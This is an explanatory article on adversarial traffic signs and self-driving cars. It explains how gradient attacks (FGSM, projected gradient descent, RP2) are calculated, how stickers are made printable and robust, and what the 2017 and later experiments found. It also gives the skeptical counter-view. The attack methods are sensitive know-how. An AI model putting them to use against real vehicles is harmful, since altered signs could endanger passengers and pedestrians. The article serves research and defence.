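# Adversarial traffic signs and fleet-wide failure in self-driving cars

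## How a car reads a sign, and how small pixel changes mislead it

An adversarial traffic sign is a road sign that someone has altered so that a car's software misreads or misses it, while a person still reads it correctly. The alteration can be a sticker, a printed overlay or projected light. Dirt and graffiti sometimes confuse the software too, but an attacker calculates an adversarial alteration from the mathematics of the model that reads the sign, or of a similar model. Researchers reported the underlying weakness in image recognition in 2013, and in 2017 a research team exploited it by putting stickers on a real stop sign.

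The cars in a self-driving fleet run copies of the same model and take software and commands from the same servers, so a flaw in the model or a break-in at the servers could affect all of them together. To judge either danger, one has to know what happens between light from a sign reaching a camera and the brakes engaging.

### From the camera to the brakes

Traffic-sign recognition is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and identifies them. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of it for at least thirteen.

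Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the vision system of a self-driving car as four stages. Sensors capture the surroundings. Processing software filters and synchronises the raw data and may merge data from several sensors. Models then detect, classify and track objects. The final stage outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. In designs of this type, the planning software uses this list instead of the images, so if a stop sign is missing from the list, the planner has no reason to stop for it.

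A self-driving car's camera captures perhaps thirty frames a second, and each frame goes to a detector, a model that finds and names objects, such as a stop sign, in the whole image. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions likely to contain objects and then label them, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate. Some systems also crop out the sign and pass it to a classifier, a model that identifies the type of sign in a picture of a single sign.

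Whether a detector recognises a sign depends a good deal on distance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the footage through several detectors. YOLO v3 found the unaltered sign in every frame from 20 metres inwards and in 80 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres. The older YOLO v2 found it in 31 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in none beyond that. By the paper's figures, a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to brake, so the detector has to recognise the sign before then. The car covers the ten metres from 25 to 15 in three quarters of a second, which gives the detector about 22 frames at 30 frames a second.

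A single frame seldom determines what the car does, because a tracker links the detections in successive frames into one object before they reach the planner. The simulated car in the 2023 study used a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object should appear next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. Once a track exists, it survives some missed frames, and the software deletes it only after enough misses in a row. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software that includes its own simulations, gives tracking as the main reason why hiding a stop sign from the detector rarely changed what the simulated car did. Commercial cars often remember signs for longer. In their 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues found a design they call spatial memorization, in which a car remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position. An attack can therefore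 often fool the model in single frames (model-level success) but almost never change what the car finally displays or does (system-level success).

The planner uses the tracked sign and its position to calculate where the car must stop and how fast it should be going at each point on the way. A controller turns this plan into throttle, steering and brake commands.

Newer systems separate the steps in this chain less clearly. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from many specialised modules towards fewer, larger models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo's software now resembles a 2024 research system, which still splits a scene into objects but describes each one by a vector, a row of numbers whose meaning the model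 learns in training. Some of those numbers probably distinguish a stop sign from a tree trunk, though no programmer chose which. A pure end-to-end system goes further and turns pixels directly into steering commands. All these designs share the weakness explained in the rest of this section, because the attacks need only a model whose output responds smoothly to its input pixels. In an end-to-end system, the attacker targets the steering command instead of the label.

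### Driver assistance, driverless taxis, and what runs where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while a person supervises and remains responsible. At level 4, the car drives itself within limits of area or conditions and needs nobody behind the wheel. In many driver-assistance cars, a misread sign puts the wrong symbol on the dashboard, and the driver can ignore it. Some cars, such as Teslas according to Wang and colleagues, react to the sign automatically, but a driver can still override them, whereas a driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to do so.

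However, a self-driving car usually has more evidence to go on. Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (laser range-finders) and 6 radars on Waymo's current vehicles, while Tesla relies on 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar. The extra sensors help less with signs than one might expect, because lidar measures shape and distance, radar tracks speed, and Waymo leaves the reading of street signs and traffic-light colours to the cameras. How the software merges the sensor data also matters. If it combines raw data or learned features early on, a disturbance in the camera images can spread into the shared representation. If each sensor reaches its own decision first, the decisions are easier to check against one another, but the software loses some of the benefit of reasoning over all the data jointly.

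The map is probably the more useful second source on signs. Before Waymo opens service in a new area, it maps details such as lane markers, kerbs and stop signs. The car uses this map as an input, which the company calls a "prior", and can use its computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. If someone hides a permanent stop sign from the cameras, the map still shows it, but a temporary sign has no such backup. The software also cannot ignore every sign missing from the map, because roadworks add real ones, so the car could still accept a false sign.

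The car makes its driving decisions on board. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains large "teacher" models, too big to run on a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do and run in the cars. According to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026), the computer that runs them sits in the boot and handles camera, lidar and radar data "within milliseconds". A separate layer, also on board, checks every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This check will catch a path that runs through a known stop line, but it can catch a missed sign only if it has evidence of the sign from a source other than the misled model.

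Training, simulation and evaluation run on servers, which also send out updates and connect the cars to remote staff. These staff play a smaller part than people often assume. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They give advice when a car requests it, and the car can reject that advice. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, which is reason enough to keep braking decisions on board.

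Other companies gave similar accounts when Senator Edward Markey asked about their remote staff in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its system accepts no remote steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla said its staff can take direct control as a last resort, but only once the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Zoox said its taxis can do without the remote link and reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, meaning the state, usually a stop, that an automated car enters when it cannot continue safely. By these accounts, no remote agent watches each approaching stop sign and corrects the model when it errs.

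### An image as numbers, and the gradient

A digital picture is a table of numbers. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, or 3,072 values in all. Cameras commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to between 0 and 1, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. Pictures this small are enough for reading signs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, trained a classifier on 32×32 images of German speed-limit signs and reached 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 per cent using 128×128 images.

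The classifier multiplies these values by weights and adds up the results. It passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, which end in one score for each type of sign, and picks the type with the highest score. To train it, engineers define a loss, written J, which is large when the correct sign has a low score. They then compute the gradient of J with respect to the weights, a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how J would change if that weight rose slightly. Shifting every weight a little against its slope lowers the loss, and millions of such shifts produce the trained model.

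An attacker can run the same computation but keep the weights fixed and calculate slopes for the 3,072 input values instead. Each slope shows whether making that value brighter or darker would push the classifier away from the right answer, and how strongly. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, which takes about as much work as a single training step on one image.

### From Szegedy to the fast gradient sign method

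Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed that small pixel changes can mislead deep networks. They expected a network good at recognising objects to tolerate tiny changes to its input, since such changes do not turn one object into another. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label to the image x + r, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. Because this problem is too hard to solve exactly, they approximated a solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, using L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine.

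The method worked on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, label all sorts of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps. They called the results adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, calculated distortions of about 0.06 reduced the network's accuracy to zero. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 1, so strong that a person can hardly read the digits, the network was still right 51 per cent of the time.

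The optimisation was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x' the altered one, and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, roughly one step in an 8-bit image, the method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network than those used for digits. On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made a simple classifier get 99.9 per cent of the images wrong, although a person can see the change and still read the digits easily. To steer the model towards one particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign,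 the attacker computes the loss for that answer and changes the pixels to lower it.

A single step has an obvious limitation. The slopes hold at x, and they may be different a short distance away. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, an extension that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. In the form now common, projected gradient descent, each step reads

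x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α·sign(∇J(x(t))) )

with a step size α smaller than ε. The clip operation pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or has left the range from 0 to 1. Attackers often begin from a random point inside those limits. The price is computing time, since ten steps need ten gradients.

### Why calculation succeeds where noise fails

A simple linear model shows why small pixel changes can have a large effect. It computes the score for "stop" by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by its own weight and adding up the products. Suppose some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is hard to notice.

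The worst direction is easy to find. Where the weight is positive the attacker lowers the value, and where it is negative the attacker raises it. Every one of the 3,072 changes then takes 0.01 × 0.031 off the score, and together they take off

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let chance choose the directions. About half the changes lower the score and half raise it, and they nearly cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the typical shift is

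√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The calculated change is 55 times as effective as the random one, though it moves no pixel any further. If "stop" leads the next sign by half a point and the other score stays the same, the calculated change lowers the "stop" score by 0.96, which is enough to reverse the order. Random noise would need to shift the score by almost 29 times its typical amount, which does not happen. For stronger noise to typically shift the score by 0.96, it would have to move each pixel value by about 1.7, but the whole range from black to white is only 1.

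The example slightly overstates the attacker's power, since a value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Real weights also differ in size. But the general rule still holds for any linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues state that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst change shifts the score by ε·m·n. For fixed ε and m, this shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They tested the fast gradient sign method on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. At ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate to 99 per cent.

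Ordinary testing misses the problem because of the same arithmetic. Engineers can drive past thousands of dirty, faded or rain-streaked signs, but nearly all that natural variation acts more like random noise than like the worst-case change. Training on noisy images does not solve the problem either. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise added to each pixel still misread 86 to 90 per cent of their adversarial examples.

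### Why trained networks have this weakness

Researchers have disagreed about how far the example applies to deep networks, which are not one linear sum. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are extremely improbable, so they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could enlarge a small change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. They noted that a low figure would prove a network safe, but a high one doesn't by itself show that the network is vulnerable, because the actual enlargement may be well below the limit.

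Goodfellow and colleagues thought the errors could be explained without the pockets. Engineers build modern networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, many small changes can add up to a large one, as in the worked example. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes this explanation as sharply at odds with the view then forming, which blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. There was good evidence for the linear view. Plain linear classifiers have the same weakness, and a one-step attack that assumes linearity works on deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the scores changed linearly over long stretches and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range, which would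 not happen if the errors lay in isolated pockets.

Later measurements contradicted the literal form of the theory. If a network really were linear around an image, the original and its altered version would lie on the same linear piece of the function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them on different pieces, with markedly more bends along the attack direction than along random ones, and concluded that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. That seems right about the assumption as stated, but it weakens the arithmetic less. The network's output can bend many times along the path and still rise most of the way. The attack probably never required exact linearity, because the thousands of small contributions only have to push mostly in the same direction.

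A simpler reason, compatible with both accounts, is that training rewards a model only for correct answers on images like those in its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, could in principle represent a function that resists these changes, but standard training never specifies that it should. They also tested two simple remedies. An ensemble of twelve networks still misread 91 per cent of adversarial images designed to fool the whole group. A model trained to capture what digits look like, as well as to tell them apart, misread 97.5 per cent of its adversarial images. So the fault is not peculiar to one badly trained network, and an attacker can exploit it without a complete theory of why it occurs.

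### Why an attack on one model often works on another

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the full knowledge of the target model needed to compute the gradient. Carmakers do not publish their models, so an outsider normally has to use a transfer attack, which means calculating the change on a model the attacker does have, called a surrogate, and using it on the target in the hope that it also works there.

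Pixel changes calculated to fool one network can also mislead another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained networks on each, so that some networks had no training images in common. They then calculated distortions against one network and tested the altered images on the others. With the smallest distortions that fooled the original network, a network of different shape trained on the same half misread 26 per cent of the images, and one trained on the other half misread 6 per cent. When the same distortions were enlarged to a size of 0.1, these figures rose to 98 and 43 per cent. Random noise of that size caused errors of under 3 per cent in both networks. An attacker who cannot inspect the target network can therefore improve the chance of success by making the changes larger, but this also makes them easier to see.

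The linear example suggests why. The attack depends on whether each pixel moves in the direction that hurts the target. If the surrogate's weights agree in sign with the target's for three pixels in four, the helpful changes outnumber the unhelpful ones by half of all pixels, and the shift is still 0.48. With agreement for only six in ten, the shift is 0.19, which is still eleven times the shift from noise, so the surrogate can be a rather poor copy of the target.

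Goodfellow and colleagues explain this partial agreement between separately trained models by arguing that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same simple linear classifier, because learning that generalises must arrive at roughly the same weights from different samples of the data. In their tests, when a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misread an adversarial image, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a strongly non-linear model. They claim only that this resemblance explains a significant share of transfer, and nobody can say in advance whether a particular sign that fools one model will also fool a particular car. Before testing on a real vehicle, Morgulis and colleagues guessed that fewer than 5 per cent of their signs would fool it.

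Cars in a fleet that run the same software have identical weights, so an attack doesn't have to transfer between different models. Whatever misleads one car will mislead the others under the same conditions.

### Changing a file and changing a sign

In most of the results above, the researcher edits the pixel values in an image file and gives the file straight to the model. On a real car, an attacker would have to change the image between the camera and the model, which means they would already have broken into the car's software.

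*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) starts from this situation, using small research cars that follow a track by camera. Code inserted just before the steering network altered the frames as they arrived. The ten-step attack pushed the steering off by 0.42 on the paper's scale, but it raised processing time by 3,360 per cent and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. It is unclear how much of the steering error came from the gradient. The stated settings were ten steps of 0.01 from a random start within a limit of 1, so the gradient steps could move a value by no more than 0.1, and the random start could account for most of the rest. An attacker with that much access to a car hardly needs adversarial pixels, because simply overwriting the network's steering command caused a larger error, 0.72, and added only 2 per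 cent to processing time.

Altering the sign itself takes no access to the car. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low, because a printed patch within its line of sight is enough. But the pattern is harder to calculate. An attacker inside the software can compute a new change for each frame and spread it over the whole picture. A sticker or print is one fixed pattern, confined to the surface of the sign, and it has to work from different distances and angles and in changing daylight. A shift of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the range from black to white, and ink, sunshine or the camera's exposure control can easily mask it.

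The usual solution, called expectation over transformation, is to build the variation into the calculation. The attacker raises the average loss over many randomly transformed copies of an image, rather than the loss for a single image, so that the final pattern works in most of them. Morgulis and colleagues started from a high-resolution sign, shrank it to the classifier's input size, calculated the change within the sign's outline, and enlarged the result for printing. At each of 3,000 optimisation steps, they drew 32 new combinations of perspective, brightness and size, for a total of 96,000 versions of the sign.

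Even so, they needed what they call relatively aggressive perturbations, unlike the invisible changes of 2013. They restricted the pattern to shades of grey so that it might pass for wear or sun damage on a speed-limit sign. This implies that people can see the pattern, though they may not find it suspicious.

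## The view that altered signs are a practical danger

Much of the case for treating altered signs as a practical danger rests on the point that an attacker can use a visible pattern if people mistake it for ordinary vandalism. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign and caused a neural network to classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The final version appeared at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in 2018.

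### Why a road sign is an easy target

The team assumes an attacker who cannot get into the car's computers. But anyone can walk up to a road sign, and the team needed only a camera and a colour printer to attack one. Stop signs in cities often carry stickers and graffiti, which drivers have learned to ignore, so an attack that looks like graffiti can, in the team's phrase, "hide in the human psyche".

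An obvious objection is that anyone who wants to cause a crash can simply take the sign down. After Schneier (2017) discussed the paper on a security blog, in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, a reader recalled a 1997 Washington Post story about three friends who stole road signs after a night of drinking. A lorry later killed three teenagers whose car drove through a junction where the stop sign was missing. So tampering with signs can already kill people in cars that don't use neural networks.

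The usual reply is that people notice and replace a missing sign, whereas an altered sign may stay up because everyone who could report it still reads it correctly. Anish Athalye, who studied such attacks at MIT, made this argument in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*. He said that a sign that looked "all psychedelic" would make people suspicious and someone would investigate, but one that looks normal to people and different to a car is "a much scarier scenario". This argument depends on people overlooking the stickers. Evtimov and colleagues thought this a reasonable assumption but ran no study to test it.

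Three members of the team also co-wrote *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), a legal paper arguing that a company that fails to anticipate this kind of trick is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security in general. In one of its imagined cases, which Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age* retells, an engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that the car accelerates. The company's founder takes the firm's own cars off the road and defaces the stop signs near a competitor's plant, and someone gets hurt. This fictional attacker has a motive, technical help and a good reason to prefer a sign that still looks normal to people.

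The technical help matters because the 2017 attack was a white-box attack, which requires knowledge of the model's internals. The team chose this setting partly because they thought engineers should design defences against the strongest opponent. They also thought a weaker attacker could do nearly as well, either by probing a car's system and building a surrogate from its responses or by using stickers calculated on another model. They tested neither method.

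### How the team calculated the stickers

The method, called Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, is a gradient attack with extra terms for the physical world. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the final version of the paper, look for the pattern of pixel changes δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

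The last term measures how well the pattern misleads the classifier f. The loss J is low when f gives y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". This loss is averaged over many pictures xᵢ of the same sign. Some are photographs that the team took from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are copies that a computer has cropped, brightened or distorted. The team included real photographs because simulated changes can miss physical effects. The function Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so if the sign appears rotated, the pattern rotates with it.

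M is the mask, a grid the size of the classifier's input with a one wherever the attacker may change the picture and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying a change by M removes any part of it outside the allowed area, so the attack does not depend on the background, which the attacker does not control and which shifts as the car moves. The mask also sets the pattern's shape, such as an octagon that covers the whole sign or a few letters that look like graffiti.

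The first term, λ·‖M·δ‖, penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ produces a fainter pattern.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot make. For each colour in the pattern, the program measures its distance from every colour on a list of printable ones and multiplies these distances. If the colour is on the list, one of the distances is zero, and so is the product. The score is the sum of the products, so a pattern that uses only colours on the list scores zero.

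The team's first graffiti stickers spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" above and below the word "STOP", and they worked only some of the time. The team suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that mattered little to the classifier. To find the parts that did matter, they ran the calculation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute changes and favours changing few pixels. The changes gathered in several small regions. The team then limited the changes to rectangular masks over those regions and ran the calculation again with the L2 norm, which is based on the squares of the changes. For the first classifier, this produced solid black and white blocks. The team thought this was because a small area needs very large changes, and the largest possible changes turn pixels fully black or white.

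The team acknowledges that adjustments by hand contributed to its reported success rates. White stickers on ordinary paper did not look fully white on camera, so the team switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. The white also blended with neighbouring colours when the software shrank the pictures, so the team made all the stickers larger than the calculation had specified. Such adjustments would be much harder for an attacker who could not test each attempt on the classifier.

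### What the classifiers read

The team trained two classifiers. The first, LISA-CNN, was a small four-layer network trained on the 17 most common sign types in an American collection of images. It classified 91 per cent of test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, used a published design and a German collection of 43 sign types, and classified 95.7 per cent of test images correctly. The team had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the collection with American ones. This network also recognised 99.4 per cent of the 181 photographs the team had taken of stop signs.

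In the laboratory test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to one side. They counted a success only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly from that position and gave the intended wrong answer for the altered one.

For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles an hour. A team member held the sign in a mostly empty car park. The researchers then took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on it. They expected a real car to skip frames in a similar way and take a majority vote among the rest.

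| Alteration | Classifier | Intended misreading | Laboratory positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | no test |
| Black and white rectangles | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
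| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | no test |

In the drive-by test, the rectangular stickers failed to fool the classifier only when the car was within about five feet of the sign, too close to react. A majority vote of the classifier's readings over the whole approach would have identified the sign as a speed limit. This is the most persuasive result in the paper because one fixed set of stickers kept working as the distance and light changed.

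The right-turn sign failed in the opposite direction. A car relying on the classifier would stop where it had no need to, and the driver behind might not expect it. The classifier misread all 15 photographs, labelling the sign "stop" in 11, "added lane" in three and "yield" in one. Its confidence in "stop" peaked at 52 per cent and in one photograph was only 13 per cent, just enough to rank first. With the rectangles on the stop sign, its average confidence in the speed limit was 62 per cent. The more accurate GTSRB-CNN had higher confidence in its errors, at 94 per cent or above in eight of its twelve intended misreadings, so better accuracy on ordinary signs gave no protection here.

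But fifteen photographs are a small sample. A pattern that worked only 80% of the time would still have about a 1 in 28 chance of succeeding in all fifteen trials, if the trials were independent. The laboratory positions are also all within about 45 feet of the sign, the distance the team says a car at 30 miles an hour needs to stop. The drive-by test covers longer distances, but only at lower speeds.

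The weakness extended beyond small networks trained on road signs. When the team put a sticker on a microwave oven, Inception-v3, a widely used general image classifier, labeled the oven a phone from nine of ten positions.

### What the team did not test

The team built both classifiers. One reader of Schneier's blog proposed a more accurate headline: "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built". The reader also thought the classifier was poor, and that it was biased towards speed limit signs because they made up about a quarter of its training images.

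The second complaint is weaker than the first. LISA-CNN recognised the stop sign without stickers in every test photograph, with an average confidence of 96.8 per cent in the set taken for comparison with the graffiti. Speed-limit signs as a group were common in its training data, but the first version of the paper lists only 141 images of the 45-mile-an-hour sign among 4,597, compared with 500 of stop signs. A general lean towards speed limits hardly explains why the classifier chose that one so consistently. The first complaint stands, because the results do not show how a carmaker's model would read the same stickers.

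In the main tests, a person also cropped each picture so that the sign filled it as in the images used for the calculation, which would not happen in a car. When the team later had a program crop the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rectangles produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN, and the abstract stickers did so 60 per cent of the time on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers gave a wrong answer, intended or not, in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. These overall error rates matter more for safety, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for anything else may fail to stop.

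The team left detectors out of the paper and attacked one separately a few months later. They also excluded the rest of the car's control system, so the experiments included no tracker, map or planner and did not test whether the stickers affected a car's braking.

### How classifiers became cars in the press

Many reports left these limits out. On 4 August 2017 Autoblog (2017) announced that researchers had "figured out how to hack self-driving cars", although it also explained that an attacker would need to know or approximate the car's algorithm. SC Media reported that the researchers had "tricked self-driving cars" in 100 per cent of test cases. Global News' *Here's how scientists convinced self-driving cars that stop signs were speed limit signs* described a car's camera deciding what the sign was. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went furthest,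 wrongly reporting that the team had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and run its tests on it.

Other writers were more careful. In *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, Morris (Fortune, 2017) reported that the team had not used a commercial system, and quoted the team's own Q&A, which said that "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving ..." *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017) said that carmakers' classifiers would probably be harder to fool than one trained on about 4,500 images, but that it was unsafe to assume such attacks would never work. That still seems a fair reading of the 2017 results.

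Journalists blurred the difference, and so did a university and some of the researchers themselves. A news page from UC San Diego, where one member of the team had studied, credited the team with showing how to trick self-driving cars into dangerous mistakes. The abstract of the legal paper by Calo and colleagues states that three of its authors had shown how to "fool a driverless car" into perceiving a stop sign as a speed limit. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post about their later attack on a detector, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) wrote that a real autonomous vehicle meeting such a sign "would not see the STOP", which might lead to a crash. They had tested a detector on video, so their claim about a real vehicle was a prediction.

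*Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, says this and similar attacks encouraged DARPA, the American military's research agency, to start a project on defences, though the article wrongly describes the black and white stickers as brightly coloured.

The looser wording has also lasted. Wang and colleagues (2024) call attacks on signs potentially cheap and easy to deploy, but note that earlier researchers had generally tested only academic models, so they set out to test production cars. In announcing that work, UC Irvine (2025) again referred to stickers that can confuse "self-driving vehicles".

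### Cars with no driver to correct them

Driverless taxis make the case for this view stronger than it was in 2017. When a person is at the wheel, a misread stop sign does harm only if that person misses it too. Suppose drivers catch nineteen in twenty such errors. Without drivers, the same stickers would cause twenty times as many cars to run the sign. Remote staff would not make up for the missing drivers, because they do not watch each junction.

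The car could still catch the error by other means. Tarek El-Gaaly, a scientist at the self-driving start-up Voyage, told reporters in 2017 that a car could use context, for example by recognising that highway speeds make no sense in a built-up area, and that several cameras and lidar could serve as a further check. Context works well against the misreading that made the sticker attack famous, a stop sign read as a 45-mile-an-hour limit, because a car can reject that limit on a residential street. But it would still need another source of information to determine that it should stop.

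A map is the check most likely to catch a misread sign. Evtimov and colleagues argued that a car might not be able to rely on a map alone, because maps go out of date, and roadworks and accidents bring temporary signs. For a company such as Waymo, which maps permanent stop signs, that objection applies only to temporary signs and those put up since the last survey. Misreading one of those signs could directly affect the car's braking, with nobody in the car to notice.

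This argument holds only if a driverless taxi's own model misreads the altered sign and the taxi's other checks fail to catch the error. The 2017 experiments showed misreadings only in classifiers that the team had built, and did not address whether other checks would catch them.

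## The view that altered signs are mostly a laboratory effect

Shortly before the sticker experiments became public, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that altered stop signs rarely fooled a camera in a moving car. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could design patterns that worked under most viewing conditions. Others have since argued that altered signs would matter little even if the patterns worked well, because a saboteur has easier methods and a self-driving car has other ways to determine where to stop.

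### Stop signs on office paper

The team took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car, at various distances and angles. They used the first 100 to attack YOLO with the fast gradient sign method, its many-step version and L-BFGS. To make YOLO miss the sign, they calculated changes that pushed all its outputs towards zero. They wanted to test strong attacks, so they let the fast method move each pixel value by a fifth of the full range, which is easy to see.

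The attacks worked on image files. YOLO found the sign in 30 per cent of the unaltered photographs, many of which showed distant signs, and in no more than 8 per cent of the altered ones. The team then cropped the pictures to the sign, recalculated the changes, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They did the same with 30 signs altered to fool a classifier they had trained, and ran YOLO on those prints too.

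| Printed signs | Missed by YOLO at 0.5 m | Missed by YOLO at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signs, unaltered | 35% | 72% |
| Fast method, calculated on YOLO | 43% | 71% |
| Many-step method, calculated on YOLO | 71% | 73% |
| L-BFGS, calculated on YOLO | 66% | 67% |
| 30 signs, unaltered | 33% | 70% |
| Fast method, calculated on the classifier | 53% | 93% |
| Many-step method, calculated on the classifier | 60% | 80% |
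| L-BFGS, calculated on the classifier | 33% | 66% |

At half a metre, the many-step attack on YOLO doubled the share of missed signs. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, but at that distance YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints. A fairer comparison counts only the signs whose unaltered print YOLO detected at the same distance. After the many-step attack, YOLO detected 32 per cent of these signs at half a metre and 86 per cent at 1.5 metres. This supports the team's claim, though the second figure covers only about 28 signs. Those were also the signs YOLO detected most easily, which may have made them harder to hide.

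The team attributes this to the camera's fixed resolution. Suppose a sign is 64 pixels wide in the image at 10 metres. At 20 metres it is 32 pixels wide, and each pixel now averages an area that four pixels covered before. If the attacker brightened some of those four and darkened others at random, the changes partly cancel, and the typical change is half as large. At 40 metres it is a quarter as large. A pattern of fine dots therefore fades with distance, while a large black block stays black.

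The results for the classifier fit this explanation. Its patterns were coarser, and the fast method's prints did more harm at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. The team accepted that an attack can work best at some distance other than the closest. But they claimed that it works only over a narrow range, so a car would read the sign correctly during most of its approach.

They also tested this on the road, fixing printed signs to a real stop sign one at a time and driving towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest, which the team attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. But the camera recorded only two frames a second. A car at 30 miles an hour travels almost seven metres between frames, so the camera would capture only about three frames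 in the last 20 metres.

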